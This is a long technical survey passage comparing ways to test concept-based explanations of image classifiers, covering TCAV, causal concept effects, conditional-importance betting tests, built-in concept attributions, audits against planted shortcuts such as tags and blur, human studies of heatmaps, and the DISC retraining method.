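The association between a concept and the output is the difference in average output between pictures with the concept and pictures without it. Directional sensitivity is the change in output for a small step along the concept direction. The causal effect is the change in output when someone changes only the concept in the picture.

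### Swapping the backgrounds

Suppose a test set has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, with water behind 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds. The 500 pictures with water then show 475 waterbirds and 25 landbirds, and the other 500 show the reverse. A classifier that uses only the bird and is always right outputs 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. Its average output is 0.95 for pictures with water and 0.05 for the rest, so the association between water and the output, measured as the difference between these averages, is 0.90. But swapping the backgrounds changes no output, so the causal effect of water is zero.

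The association is nearly as uninformative when the classifier does use the background. The classifier in the table outputs a weighted average of two parts, one that uses only the bird and one that uses only the background.

| Weight on the background | Association | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

We could try to correct the association by comparing only birds of the same kind. Among waterbirds, the bird-only classifier gives the same output with and without water, so the difference correctly falls to zero. This works here because the two groups differ only in the water. In ordinary photographs, a waterbird on a lake may also be farther from the camera, with its feet out of sight, and those differences could change the output even if the classifier ignores the water.

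Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, argue that we usually can't account for all such differences, so they define the effect through interventions:

CaCE = E[*f(I)* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f(I)* | do(*C* = 0)].

Here *f(I)* is the classifier's output for image *I*, E is the average, and *C* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent. The "do" means that someone sets the concept to that value, rather than selecting images that already have it. Without the two "do"s, the formula gives the association.

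The definition assumes that we can change one concept and keep all the others. Goyal and colleagues point out that this can fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, we can't make a scene night-time while keeping it noon.

The effect also depends on how the new image is made. A classifier may respond more to a lake pasted behind a bird than to a whole scene repainted with reflections and wet feathers, or the reverse. Because the effect is an average, large responses in opposite directions can cancel out. If water raised the output by 0.3 in half the pictures and lowered it by 0.3 in the rest, the causal effect would be zero.

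### Estimating the effect with edited images

Been Kim, the first author of the original TCAV paper, also co-wrote the paper on causal effects. Kim and three co-authors tested TCAV on classifiers whose true causal effects they could calculate because they had built the images themselves.

One set showed red and green bars like those Schrouff and colleagues used to test ICS, again with orientation as the class and colour as the concept. The other showed bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in a fixed place. The researchers chose these two rooms because they are easy to confuse. With rooms that looked more different, the classifiers tended to ignore the object, even when it was a useful clue.

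For most photographs, nobody can calculate the true effect, so Goyal and colleagues also estimated it with a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of image generator. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and its decoder builds a picture from a code, a class label and a concept label. In the "decoder only" method, they decoded a random code with and without the concept and compared the classifier's two outputs. In the "encode and flip" method, they encoded a real picture, decoded it with the opposite concept label, and compared the result with the original.

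| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encode and flip | Association | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
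| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The top row repeats the bird example with less extreme numbers. If the classes are the same size, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would have an association of 0.20. The measured association is 0.21.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a TCAV score is the share of pictures for which a little more red would raise the output, while the causal effect is how much the output changes. A score of 1.00 can therefore be correct alongside an effect of 0.58. The top row is more of a problem for TCAV, since 0.76 suggests a fairly consistent effect and there was none. However, the paper gives only one TCAV score per classifier and doesn't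 compare it with the scores of random directions, which can also be high.

Within each set of images, the TCAV score never falls as the true effect rises. The association rises in the same order, so the table can't show which of the two the score follows. Another classifier in the same study ignored colour, even though 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars it was trained on were red. Its true effect was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0, higher than the 0.96 of a classifier with a true effect of 0.39. In this case, at least, the score followed the correlation in the training data rather than the classifier's reliance on colour.

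The decoder-only estimates were always within about 0.06 of the true effect. The encode-and-flip estimates were often around half the true effect, and for one classifier the estimate was 0.04 instead of 0.39. The advantage of encode-and-flip is that it works on individual pictures. For example, one classifier had learned to tell women from men on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a picture of a woman with glasses an 88% probability of "woman", but gave the version without glasses only 40%.

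An image generator can also learn the correlation it is supposed to break. If bicycles and cars usually appear together in its training pictures, it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. The researchers suggest two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless label should have almost none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and changing the meaningless label had an effect of 0.003. They caution that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate right.

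The true effect of blonde hair in celebrity portraits was unknown, so the encode-and-flip estimates were compared with estimates from StarGAN, another image-editing model. The two sets matched to within about 0.01. But if both models also changed the make-up whenever they changed the hair, both sets of estimates would be wrong in the same way.

### Pushing activations instead

Measuring directional sensitivity also involves an intervention, but one that changes the activations rather than the picture. The score therefore predicts the effect of editing the picture only under certain conditions.

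Let *a₀* be the activations of a picture without water and *a₁* the activations after someone adds water. With *h* for the rest of the network, the edit changes the logit by *h(a₁)* − *h(a₀)*. Suppose the edit moves the activations a distance *d* exactly along the concept direction, and the logit changes at a constant rate on the way. Then

*h(a₁)* − *h(a₀)* = *d* × *S(x)*,

where *S(x)* is the directional sensitivity. Saturation breaks the constant rate. An entangled direction, which represents several properties at once, breaks the assumption about where the edit leads, because the push then changes all of those properties together.

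Even with an ideal direction, we still need to know *d*, the distance that adding the concept moves the activations. With a sensitivity of 2, adding a lake changes the logit by 0.2 if it moves the activations by 0.1, and by 20 if it moves them by 10. The TCAV score contains no information about this distance.

A push can also lead to activations that no picture would produce. Suppose two units detect water, so their activations *a* and *b* are almost equal in every picture, and the logit is 10*a* − 10*b*. The logit is then close to zero whether or not there is water. The true direction for water is about (0.71, 0.71), which gives a sensitivity of zero. But with a limited number of example pictures, someone might learn (0.8, 0.6) instead. The sensitivity is then 10 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.6 = 2 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1. A step of length 1 in this direction raises the logit by 2, but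 only because it moves *a* and *b* further apart than they are in any picture.

Longer steps, such as those in RCAV, better show the effect of a substantial change, but they can move the activations further from those a real picture produces. Edited images have a similar weakness. A cut-out bird on a new background may have unnaturally sharp edges, and the classifier may react to those.

Pushing activations along a concept direction is the right way to learn how the later layers use the information they receive, for example before changing those layers. Testing the classifier on edited photographs gives more direct evidence for a claim about water in photographs.

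### Important given the other concepts

When editing the pictures isn't practical, we can at least ask whether a concept still predicts the output once we know the other concepts. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, turn this into a statistical test. Let *Ŷ* be the classifier's output for one class and *Z_j* a picture's position along the direction for concept *j*. They call a concept globally important if *Ŷ* and *Z_j* are statistically dependent across a population of pictures. A concept is conditionally important if *Ŷ* and *Z_j* are dependent among pictures with the same positions on all the other listed concepts.

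For example, a classifier's score for the class "dog" may be higher for pictures with a stick, because sticks tend to appear with dogs. But among pictures with the same evidence of tails and paws, the stick may make no difference to the score. "Stick" is then globally important but not important given the other concepts.

Teneggi and Sulam also warn against confusing dependence with the angle between a concept direction and a linear classifier's weights, which determines directional sensitivity. For example, if the bird-only classifier has one unit that detects the bird and another that detects water, its output has zero sensitivity to the water unit. But the output and the water unit are still strongly dependent, because water and waterbirds tend to appear together.

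A logit can also be sensitive to a unit without being associated with it. Suppose two units have jointly normal activations *a* and *b*, each with variance 1, and a correlation of −0.5, and the logit is *a* + 0.5*b*. The logit's sensitivity to *b* is 0.5. But when *b* is high, *a* is lower on average by just enough to cancel *b*'s effect, so the logit and *b* are statistically independent. A search for associations would miss *b*, although changing it changes the logit.

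To test conditional importance, Teneggi and Sulam replace each picture's value for "stick" with a substitute, drawn at random from values that are plausible given its tail, paws and other concepts. If "stick" adds no information about the output, the real and substituted combinations should look alike. They test this with a betting game. A player starts with a wealth of 1 and in each round bets a fraction *v* of it that a scoring rule, learned from earlier pictures, will rate the real combination above the substitute. The payoff κ lies between −1 and 1, and the wealth changes to

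new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *v*κ).

If the concept is unimportant, the game is fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, the player therefore needs a wealth of 20. Someone who bet half their wealth each round and always had a payoff of 0.5 would multiply their wealth by 1.25 per round and reach 20 in 14 rounds.

Testing many concepts requires stricter thresholds. With 20 concepts, the first to pass needs a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%, which TCAV's usual correction doesn't do. Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly they pass, though they have no proof yet about how long the tests take. The guarantee for their conditional test requires realistic substitutes, and in real applications they have to estimate which values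 are plausible.

Conditional importance depends on which concepts are on the list. For the bird-only classifier, "water" is unimportant given an accurate measure of the kind of bird. But if the list contained only backgrounds, "water" would seem important, because it would be the best available predictor of the kind of bird. Overlapping concepts can cause the opposite error. If the list contained both "water" and "lake", and the two nearly always occurred together, each could seem unimportant given the other, even for a classifier that relied only on the background.

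A version of the test for a single picture compares the classifier's outputs for two sets of activations. One set matches the picture on some chosen concepts, such as its tail and paws, and the other also matches it on "stick". If the outputs follow different distributions, "stick" is important for that picture given the chosen concepts. Sampling realistic activations avoids the problem of the two units that always match. But the two sets may also differ in something unlisted, such as grass, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the stick.

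### Building the trace into the network

Another approach is to build a network whose logits are sums of concept contributions, so nobody has to estimate those contributions afterwards. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this with two components.

One is a B-cos network. Each of its units multiplies a weighted sum by a measure of how well its weights match the input:

output = (*w · x*) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|^(B−1),

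where *w* has length 1 and B is a constant. There are no added constants, so for any given picture, a whole stack of layers amounts to one set of weights applied to the input. The other component is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations at a chosen layer as a combination of a small number of learned concepts. The later layers receive only this rewritten version, so nothing can bypass the concepts. In one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

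The contributions add up to the logit exactly, but they don't show how the logit would change if a concept were removed, because the weights depend on the input. Suppose B is 2, a unit has weights (1, 0), and two concepts supply the inputs 3 and 4. The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8, all of it contributed by the first concept. Removing the second concept changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The second concept therefore lowered the output by 1.2, even though its contribution was 0.

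Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested separately whether large contributions identify the concepts that matter. They deleted concepts from the layer in order of contribution, for 8 pictures from each of 50 ImageNet classes, and tracked how fast the logit and the accuracy fell. Both fell faster with this order than with an order based on gradients or on Sobol indices, a measure that uses many random deletions. In early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every picture, but ordering by contribution still worked best when they left those concepts in place. This is good evidence about the network's internal computation, though deleting a concept from the layer is again an intervention on activations.

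Their networks lost less than 3% in ImageNet accuracy compared with the original B-cos networks, and took less than 0.2 milliseconds longer per picture. The more serious limitation is that the method requires this kind of network, so it can't be used to audit an ordinary classifier that is already deployed. The user also can't choose the concepts in advance. The autoencoder learns 8,192 or 16,384 of them, and a person or a labelling program has to work out what they represent. When a network mistook basketball for volleyball, concepts that appeared to represent balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to the logits for both sports. How much a concept contributed doesn't show whether "jersey" is the right name for it.

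### Checking each concept separately

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and it can be more faithful for one concept than for another. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences using 40 photographs of the retina. They audited MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt. Both systems report how strongly lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc appear in a photograph.

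They divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 versions of it with different regions blacked out. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly blacking out regions affected a concept's own evidence and how much the system's response to that concept changed. The table gives the range over four image collections, using one of the paper's two ways of weighting the altered images.

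| Concept | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

For the vision-language model, the correlation was statistically significant for vessels in all four collections, but not for lesions or the optic disc in any of them. A single faithfulness score for the whole system would have hidden this difference. The exact values are uncertain because there were only ten photographs per collection.

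The correlation for vessels may partly reflect how much of the photograph was left, because vessels run across most of the retina and blacking out almost any region removes some of them. Black patches also don't look like anything in a real retina. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge this problem and state that their audit gives no causal proof. The audit also examines only the concepts, so it would not reveal a system that detected lesions perfectly but based its diagnosis on something else.

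### Sensitivity as a source of hypotheses

Directional sensitivity is still useful, mainly because it takes less work than the alternatives. Editing images requires a good generator or hand-made pictures for every concept, and conditional tests require a well-chosen list of concepts. Directional sensitivity works on an ordinary trained network and needs only a few dozen example pictures per concept, so it is suitable for deciding which concepts deserve a proper experiment.

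Suppose an auditor has 200 candidate concepts, of which 10 affect the classifier's decisions. If a sensitivity test flags 8 of those 10 and 19 of the other 190, the auditor needs edited images for 27 concepts instead of 200. Nineteen of the 27 are false alarms, and experiments with the edited images will show which ones.

The diabetic retinopathy model that Kim and colleagues studied would have been a good candidate for such an experiment. To test whether it gave aneurysms too much weight in mild cases, someone could edit the aneurysms out of photographs it had wrongly classified as grade 2 and see whether its prediction changed to grade 1.

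The auditor's two missed concepts are a bigger problem than the false alarms because nobody would run the experiment that could reveal them. Saturation or a poorly learned direction can give an important concept a score that looks like chance. A concept that is suspect for independent reasons, such as metal tokens in the X-rays from one hospital, is worth testing on edited images even when its sensitivity is low.

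## Tests on classifiers whose shortcut is known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts an ordinary classifier uses, so nobody can count how many of them a sensitivity test finds. Researchers can instead create the shortcut themselves by adding a property to the training pictures of one class, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. They then train a classifier on the altered set and check whether an explanation method identifies the property. The tests of RCAV on tissue with altered contrast, Causal Concept Effect on coloured bars and TCAV on the Elements pictures all used artificial properties in this way.

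When a classifier relies on the tag, the result is a hit if the method reports the tag and a miss if it doesn't. A false alarm is a report that the tag matters to a classifier that ignores it. Counting false alarms requires a clean classifier, trained without the link between tag and class, and audit pictures that contain the tag. For TCAV, a reasonable rule is to count the tag as reported if its score is clearly outside the range of scores from meaningless directions.

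### Checking that the classifier uses the shortcut

Putting a correlation into the training data doesn't guarantee that the classifier will use it. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes a plan to use Waterbirds for this kind of test. The three models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, didn't seem to pick up the link between birds and backgrounds, so the researchers dropped the test. If they had assumed that the models used the background, they would have counted correct explanations as misses.

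In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure a classifier's reliance on a planted signal with a spurious score. They take pictures that lack the signal and that the classifier doesn't assign to the class linked to it, then add the signal. The score is the fraction of pictures that switch to that class, so if 180 out of 200 switch, it is 0.90. They treat a classifier as relying on the signal if its score is above 0.85, and as clean if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and class.

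These thresholds leave out networks that a shortcut affects only moderately, which probably includes many networks with natural shortcuts. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained misclassified 40% of the pictures in its worst group, so the background affected it far more than it would affect a clean network, but far less than the thresholds require.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) applies a similar check to sound. It compares a classifier's performance on the same test with and without the planted sound to see whether the classifier has learned the shortcut. When the classifier has learned it, the explanation scores 1 for naming that sound and 0 for missing it.

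*E-TCAV* instead uses a correlation that was already in the data. In the CelebA portraits, 99.35% of people with blonde hair don't wear a necktie, so a network that predicts hair colour may learn to treat a necktie as evidence against "blonde". *E-TCAV* therefore predicts a low TCAV score for neckties. But without the same percentage for other hair colours, we can't tell how strong the correlation is. A score near 0.5 could mean either that TCAV missed the shortcut or that the network didn't rely on neckties.

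### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues included a test of this kind in the original TCAV paper. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. At a noise level of *p* = 0, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" on it. At *p* = 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one.

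The experiment used four networks, each trained with a different noise level. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. Each network was then tested on pictures without captions to find out which it used. High accuracy meant the network could do the task from the picture alone, while low accuracy meant it had depended on the caption.

TCAV needed one direction for the picture and one for the caption. The picture direction was learned from the class's own images, and the caption direction from images in which all the pixels outside the caption had been randomly shuffled.

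For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption and others more on the picture. As the captions became less reliable, both accuracy without them and the TCAV score for the picture rose. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scores closely match the truth.

They show this only in a chart of four networks and two classes, and they don't report a correlation or an error. The approximate truth, accuracy on pictures without captions, also shows only whether the picture is enough for a correct answer, not whether a wrong caption can override it. Suppose a picture of a cab adds 3 to the cab logit and the caption "cucumber" adds 5 to the cucumber logit. Without a caption, the network correctly answers "cab", so its accuracy on such pictures could be perfect, but with this caption it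 answers "cucumber". Testing the networks on pictures with wrong captions would have shown whether captions override pictures.

The concepts were also unusually easy to define. Pictures of cabs are almost the same as the class "cab", and the caption examples contained the same words that the networks had seen in training.

### What people learned from the heatmaps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from heatmaps if the picture or the caption mattered more. They recruited 50 people online and used the networks with 0% and 100% noise. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture.

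Each person saw results from one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and heatmap method. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their heatmaps. They rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on 10-point scales, and their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

People shown the heatmaps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty people did six tasks each, giving 300 answers, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points even if we treat all the answers as independent. The result is therefore consistent with guessing and rules out accuracy much above 60%.

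People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one heatmap method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so someone with only one method could not have known whether to trust it. For cabs, people thought the caption mattered more than the picture to the network trained with 0% noise, although that network mainly used the picture.

This is good evidence against using these heatmaps to compare a caption with a picture, but the participants never saw TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV.

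### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues planted shortcuts in X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the task was to place each child in one of five age categories, and the shortcut marked the "pre-puberty" class. The researchers trained five networks for each condition.

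The study compared three types of explanation. Four heatmap methods scored the pixels of each picture by their importance to the network's output. TCAV measured the network's sensitivity to concepts, including the planted signals and six parts of the hand that radiologists examine to judge a child's age. Influence functions ranked the training pictures by their estimated effect on the network's loss on a given test picture.

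For heatmaps, they used structural similarity to measure how alike two maps look. The score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the range over the four heatmap methods for the hand X-rays. The ideal map marks only the planted signal.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network and the ideal map, on pictures with the signal | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
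| Shortcut network and clean network, on pictures without the signal | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, on pictures with the signal | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The top row describes an auditor who already suspects the tag and looks at pictures that contain it. The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well but not the blur. (For blur, another table in the paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, so the size of that difference is uncertain.)

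But the heatmaps also marked the tag when the network ignored it. The similarity between the clean network's maps and the ideal map for the shortcut network was between 0.46 and 0.61. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, scored highest both on this comparison and on finding the real shortcut. That fits earlier findings that its maps barely depend on the network's later layers.

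The middle row describes an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem to this auditor. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two networks were only weakly similar. However, a real auditor has no clean network for comparison, and a map can differ from the clean network's map without looking suspicious.

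When the researchers tested each shortcut concept directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between the clean network and the shortcut networks, so an auditor who didn't think to test the tag would have seen nothing unusual.

They also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, but the evidence for this is unclear. Their false-alarm measure compares the clean network with the shortcut network on the planted signal, and they define high similarity as a bad sign. Yet they found no significant difference between the two and interpret this as a good result. They may have compared something else in practice, since a test that detects the planted signal should find a difference between a network that uses it and one that doesn't.

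The rankings of training pictures could also be misleading. A common check on such rankings is whether the most influential pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. The shortcut networks did better on this check, presumably because the tag made pictures of the class more alike. Someone who used the check to judge the networks would have trusted the faulty ones more.

### Whether a warning helps people

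Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some were warned about possible spurious signals. All of them rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
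|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only group that clearly rejected the classifier that used a shortcut was the one that received a warning and saw TCAV results. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV can help people confirm a visible shortcut that they already suspect.

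The warning lowered the TCAV group's median rating by one point for both classifiers, so the difference between the two classifiers was one point with or without it. The warning may therefore have made people stricter without making them better at telling a faulty classifier from a sound one, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, and its subtitle claims that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown. The measure shows whether an explanation contains information about the shortcut. A person needs that information to notice the shortcut from the explanation, but may still miss it.

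### Newer tests of concept directions

The most encouraging recent result for directional sensitivity is in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies models that take pictures and text and answer in text, rather than plain image classifiers. It gets a concept direction by using a separate image-and-text model to score how well each picture matches a word, then fitting a linear regression from the activations to those scores. It averages the directional sensitivities over the pictures instead of counting their signs.

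In one study, researchers trained OpenFlamingo-4B on simple drawings with eight pairs of features, such as red or green objects and squares or circles. By changing how strongly each feature correlated with the label, they produced models that relied on it to different degrees. They then compared the concept sensitivity with the measured effect of intervening on the feature.

Across 800 combinations, the correlation between sensitivity and effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. The other two pairs concerned position, such as left or right, and showed no significant positive correlation. The tag in Adebayo and colleagues' test had a fixed position but was identified by its appearance, so this weakness would not have affected the test.

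Janizek and colleagues also tested features that correlated negatively with the label in the training data (−0.8) but positively in the audit pictures. Directional sensitivity had the correct sign in 92% of 60 cases. A method that only measured correlations between features and outputs was right in 18%, because its results mostly reflected the correlation in the audit pictures.

This is compatible with the false alarms that Rane and colleagues found when they inserted a microscope lens or a timestamp into skin photographs, because the two tests measured different things. Janizek and colleagues checked the sign of an effect for features that the model had seen in training. In the skin photographs, the inserted concepts were irrelevant, so the correct score was zero. A method can be good at getting the sign right and still give clearly nonzero scores to irrelevant concepts.

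In the test on skin photographs, scores from the usual kind of concept direction were also unstable. The timestamp's share of the total importance varied from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets, while an even split among the nine artefacts and nine classes would give each 5.6%. The scores also differed only slightly and inconsistently between a clean network and one trained with a lens in 40% of the melanoma pictures, so they are weak at finding a real shortcut as well as prone to false alarms.

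Some caution is warranted because Rane and colleagues were testing their own method, ICON, against these scores. However, the team included Pahde and Dreyer, who had earlier argued for pattern directions, so it is unlikely to have set up the pattern-direction comparison carelessly.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, tested TCAV on more realistic concepts. They measured the true importance of a concept by blacking out the region that shows it, such as a person's glasses, and recording how much the class probability changed. Then they checked how well TCAV and their own method, Hide and Seek, ranked the concepts by importance. The table gives the rank correlations on portraits (CelebA) and everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff).

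| Network | TCAV, portraits | Hide and Seek, portraits | TCAV, scenes | Hide and Seek, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| ViT | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

TCAV did badly, especially on scenes. But Hide and Seek had an advantage in this comparison because it also works by hiding the region that shows a concept and measuring the change in probability, as Tokas and colleagues acknowledge. They also removed 27 of the 170 concepts in their scene collection because these had wrongly labelled example pictures. Milder errors in the remaining concepts could have harmed TCAV, which learns its directions from the example pictures.

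To get evidence that didn't depend on hiding regions, they planted a shortcut by adding a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10 percentage points. As the share rose, the networks relied more on the block and did worse on pictures without it, so the scores for real concepts, such as smiling, should have fallen. For Hide and Seek, the average size of these scores correlated with the networks' reliance on real concepts at 0.85 on portraits and 0.82 on scenes. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and neither was significant.

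This may be because the TCAV score ignores the size of the sensitivities. A mean sensitivity might have followed the decline more closely. Tokas and colleagues never scored the block itself, so their experiment doesn't show whether TCAV would have detected it.

Their result suggests that unusually low scores for all the listed concepts could be a sign of an unlisted shortcut. But they saw the decline by comparing 11 networks trained with different amounts of the shortcut, so an auditor with a single network wouldn't know what scores to expect.

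### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

In most of these tests, the researchers knew what they had planted and gave the method the right concept, so they tested whether it could confirm a suspected shortcut. *Position* (2025), which discusses tools for discovery, defines an unknown concept as one that the investigator can't specify in advance. Finding such a concept involves more steps than confirming a suspected one, and a test with a planted shortcut usually covers only one of them.

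Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsuspected shortcut is on the auditor's list of concepts, that the method flags a listed shortcut 90% of the time, and that the auditor recognises a flagged shortcut as a problem 80% of the time. The chance of discovering the shortcut is then 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 22%. A test in which the researchers supply the concept measures only the 90% detection rate.

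Even that figure is probably too high for natural shortcuts. A planted tag looks the same in every picture, so the examples used to learn its direction can show that exact tag. Natural properties vary more, so their directions are harder to learn and more likely to represent something else. Of the signals Adebayo and colleagues used, blur was the least like an object, and TCAV missed it even when they tested for it.

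Testing a much longer list of concepts can improve the chance of discovery. Janizek and colleagues screen the 20,000 most common English words, along with medical terms, and treat the top results as hypotheses to check by editing pictures. Their correction for 20,000 tests requires a p-value below 0.0000025. But as with TCAV's original t-test, more repetitions make the p-values smaller, so the ranking is more informative than the significance test.

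A program can also propose the concepts. ACE, a method from 2019, cuts pictures into segments and groups similar segments into concepts, so it can only score concepts that appear as segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation on their pictures, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

*S²COPE* (2026) describes a newer method that generates names for concepts, and tests it on 29,967 photographs of skin lesions. The photographs contain coloured calibration patches, mostly next to benign lesions. Without any information about artefacts, the method produced phrases such as "green circular patch". The names alone show only that the patches are in the photographs. Stronger evidence that the classifier relies on them came from pasting a patch next to malignant lesions it had labelled correctly, after which it mislabelled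 74.9% of them. People still needed labels for the patches to choose which generated concepts to act on.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates that choice too. Its method looks for features that contribute strongly to a class inside the network but rarely occur with that class in a reference set of pictures, and the paper reports examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a vision transformer. The method needs reference pictures in which the shortcut isn't correlated with the class. If most waterbirds in the reference set were on water, the method would treat water as a normal part of the class.

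BEE's link between firemen and the class "fire truck" is a better-supported discovery, because nobody had planted it and adding firemen to pictures of peafowl changed the classifier's answers. But successes like this don't show what fraction of shortcuts an audit misses, since nobody knows how many others the classifier has. Measuring that would take a blind test, in which one team plants several kinds of shortcut in some networks and none in others, and another team audits all of them with its own list of concepts.

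## Changing the model to see whether the concept mattered

Suppose a sensitivity score suggests that a cat classifier relies on beds. We can check this by weakening the classifier's link between beds and cats, then testing it on pictures where the two don't go together. If the classifier did rely on beds, its accuracy on those pictures should rise. Weakening its link to a randomly chosen concept by the same amount should raise accuracy much less. This comparison is essential because many changes to training make a classifier more accurate without affecting the suspected shortcut in particular.

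### Mixing beds into the dog pictures

DISC weakens the link by altering the training pictures. If "bed" has a high DISC sensitivity and belongs to the class "cat", DISC blends pictures of beds into pictures of dogs. With *X* for the dog picture and *X_C* for the concept picture, the blend is

*X′* = λ*X* + (1 − λ)*X_C*,

computed pixel by pixel, and the label stays "dog". Wu and colleagues draw λ at random between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, so the bed makes up half of a typical blend. When several concepts belong to "cat", DISC chooses among them in proportion to their sensitivities. If "bed" had a sensitivity of 0.06 and "curtain" 0.02, three-quarters of the blends would contain beds.

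The result looks more like a double exposure than a dog on a bed, but bed features now appear with both labels, so they are less useful for predicting "cat". Wu and colleagues prefer this to removing the beds from the cat pictures, which they warn could add noise and cause overfitting.

The table compares DISC with ordinary training and with the best of the other methods they tested. The first three rows give worst-group accuracy.

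| Image set | Ordinary training | Best rival | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 66.0% (GroupDRO) | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 90.6% (GroupDRO) | 88.7% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 35.7% (data augmentation) | 36.1% |
| ISIC (AUROC) | 36.4% | 45.5% (IRM) | 55.1% |

GroupDRO (Sagawa et al.) gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features that predict the label equally well in every environment.

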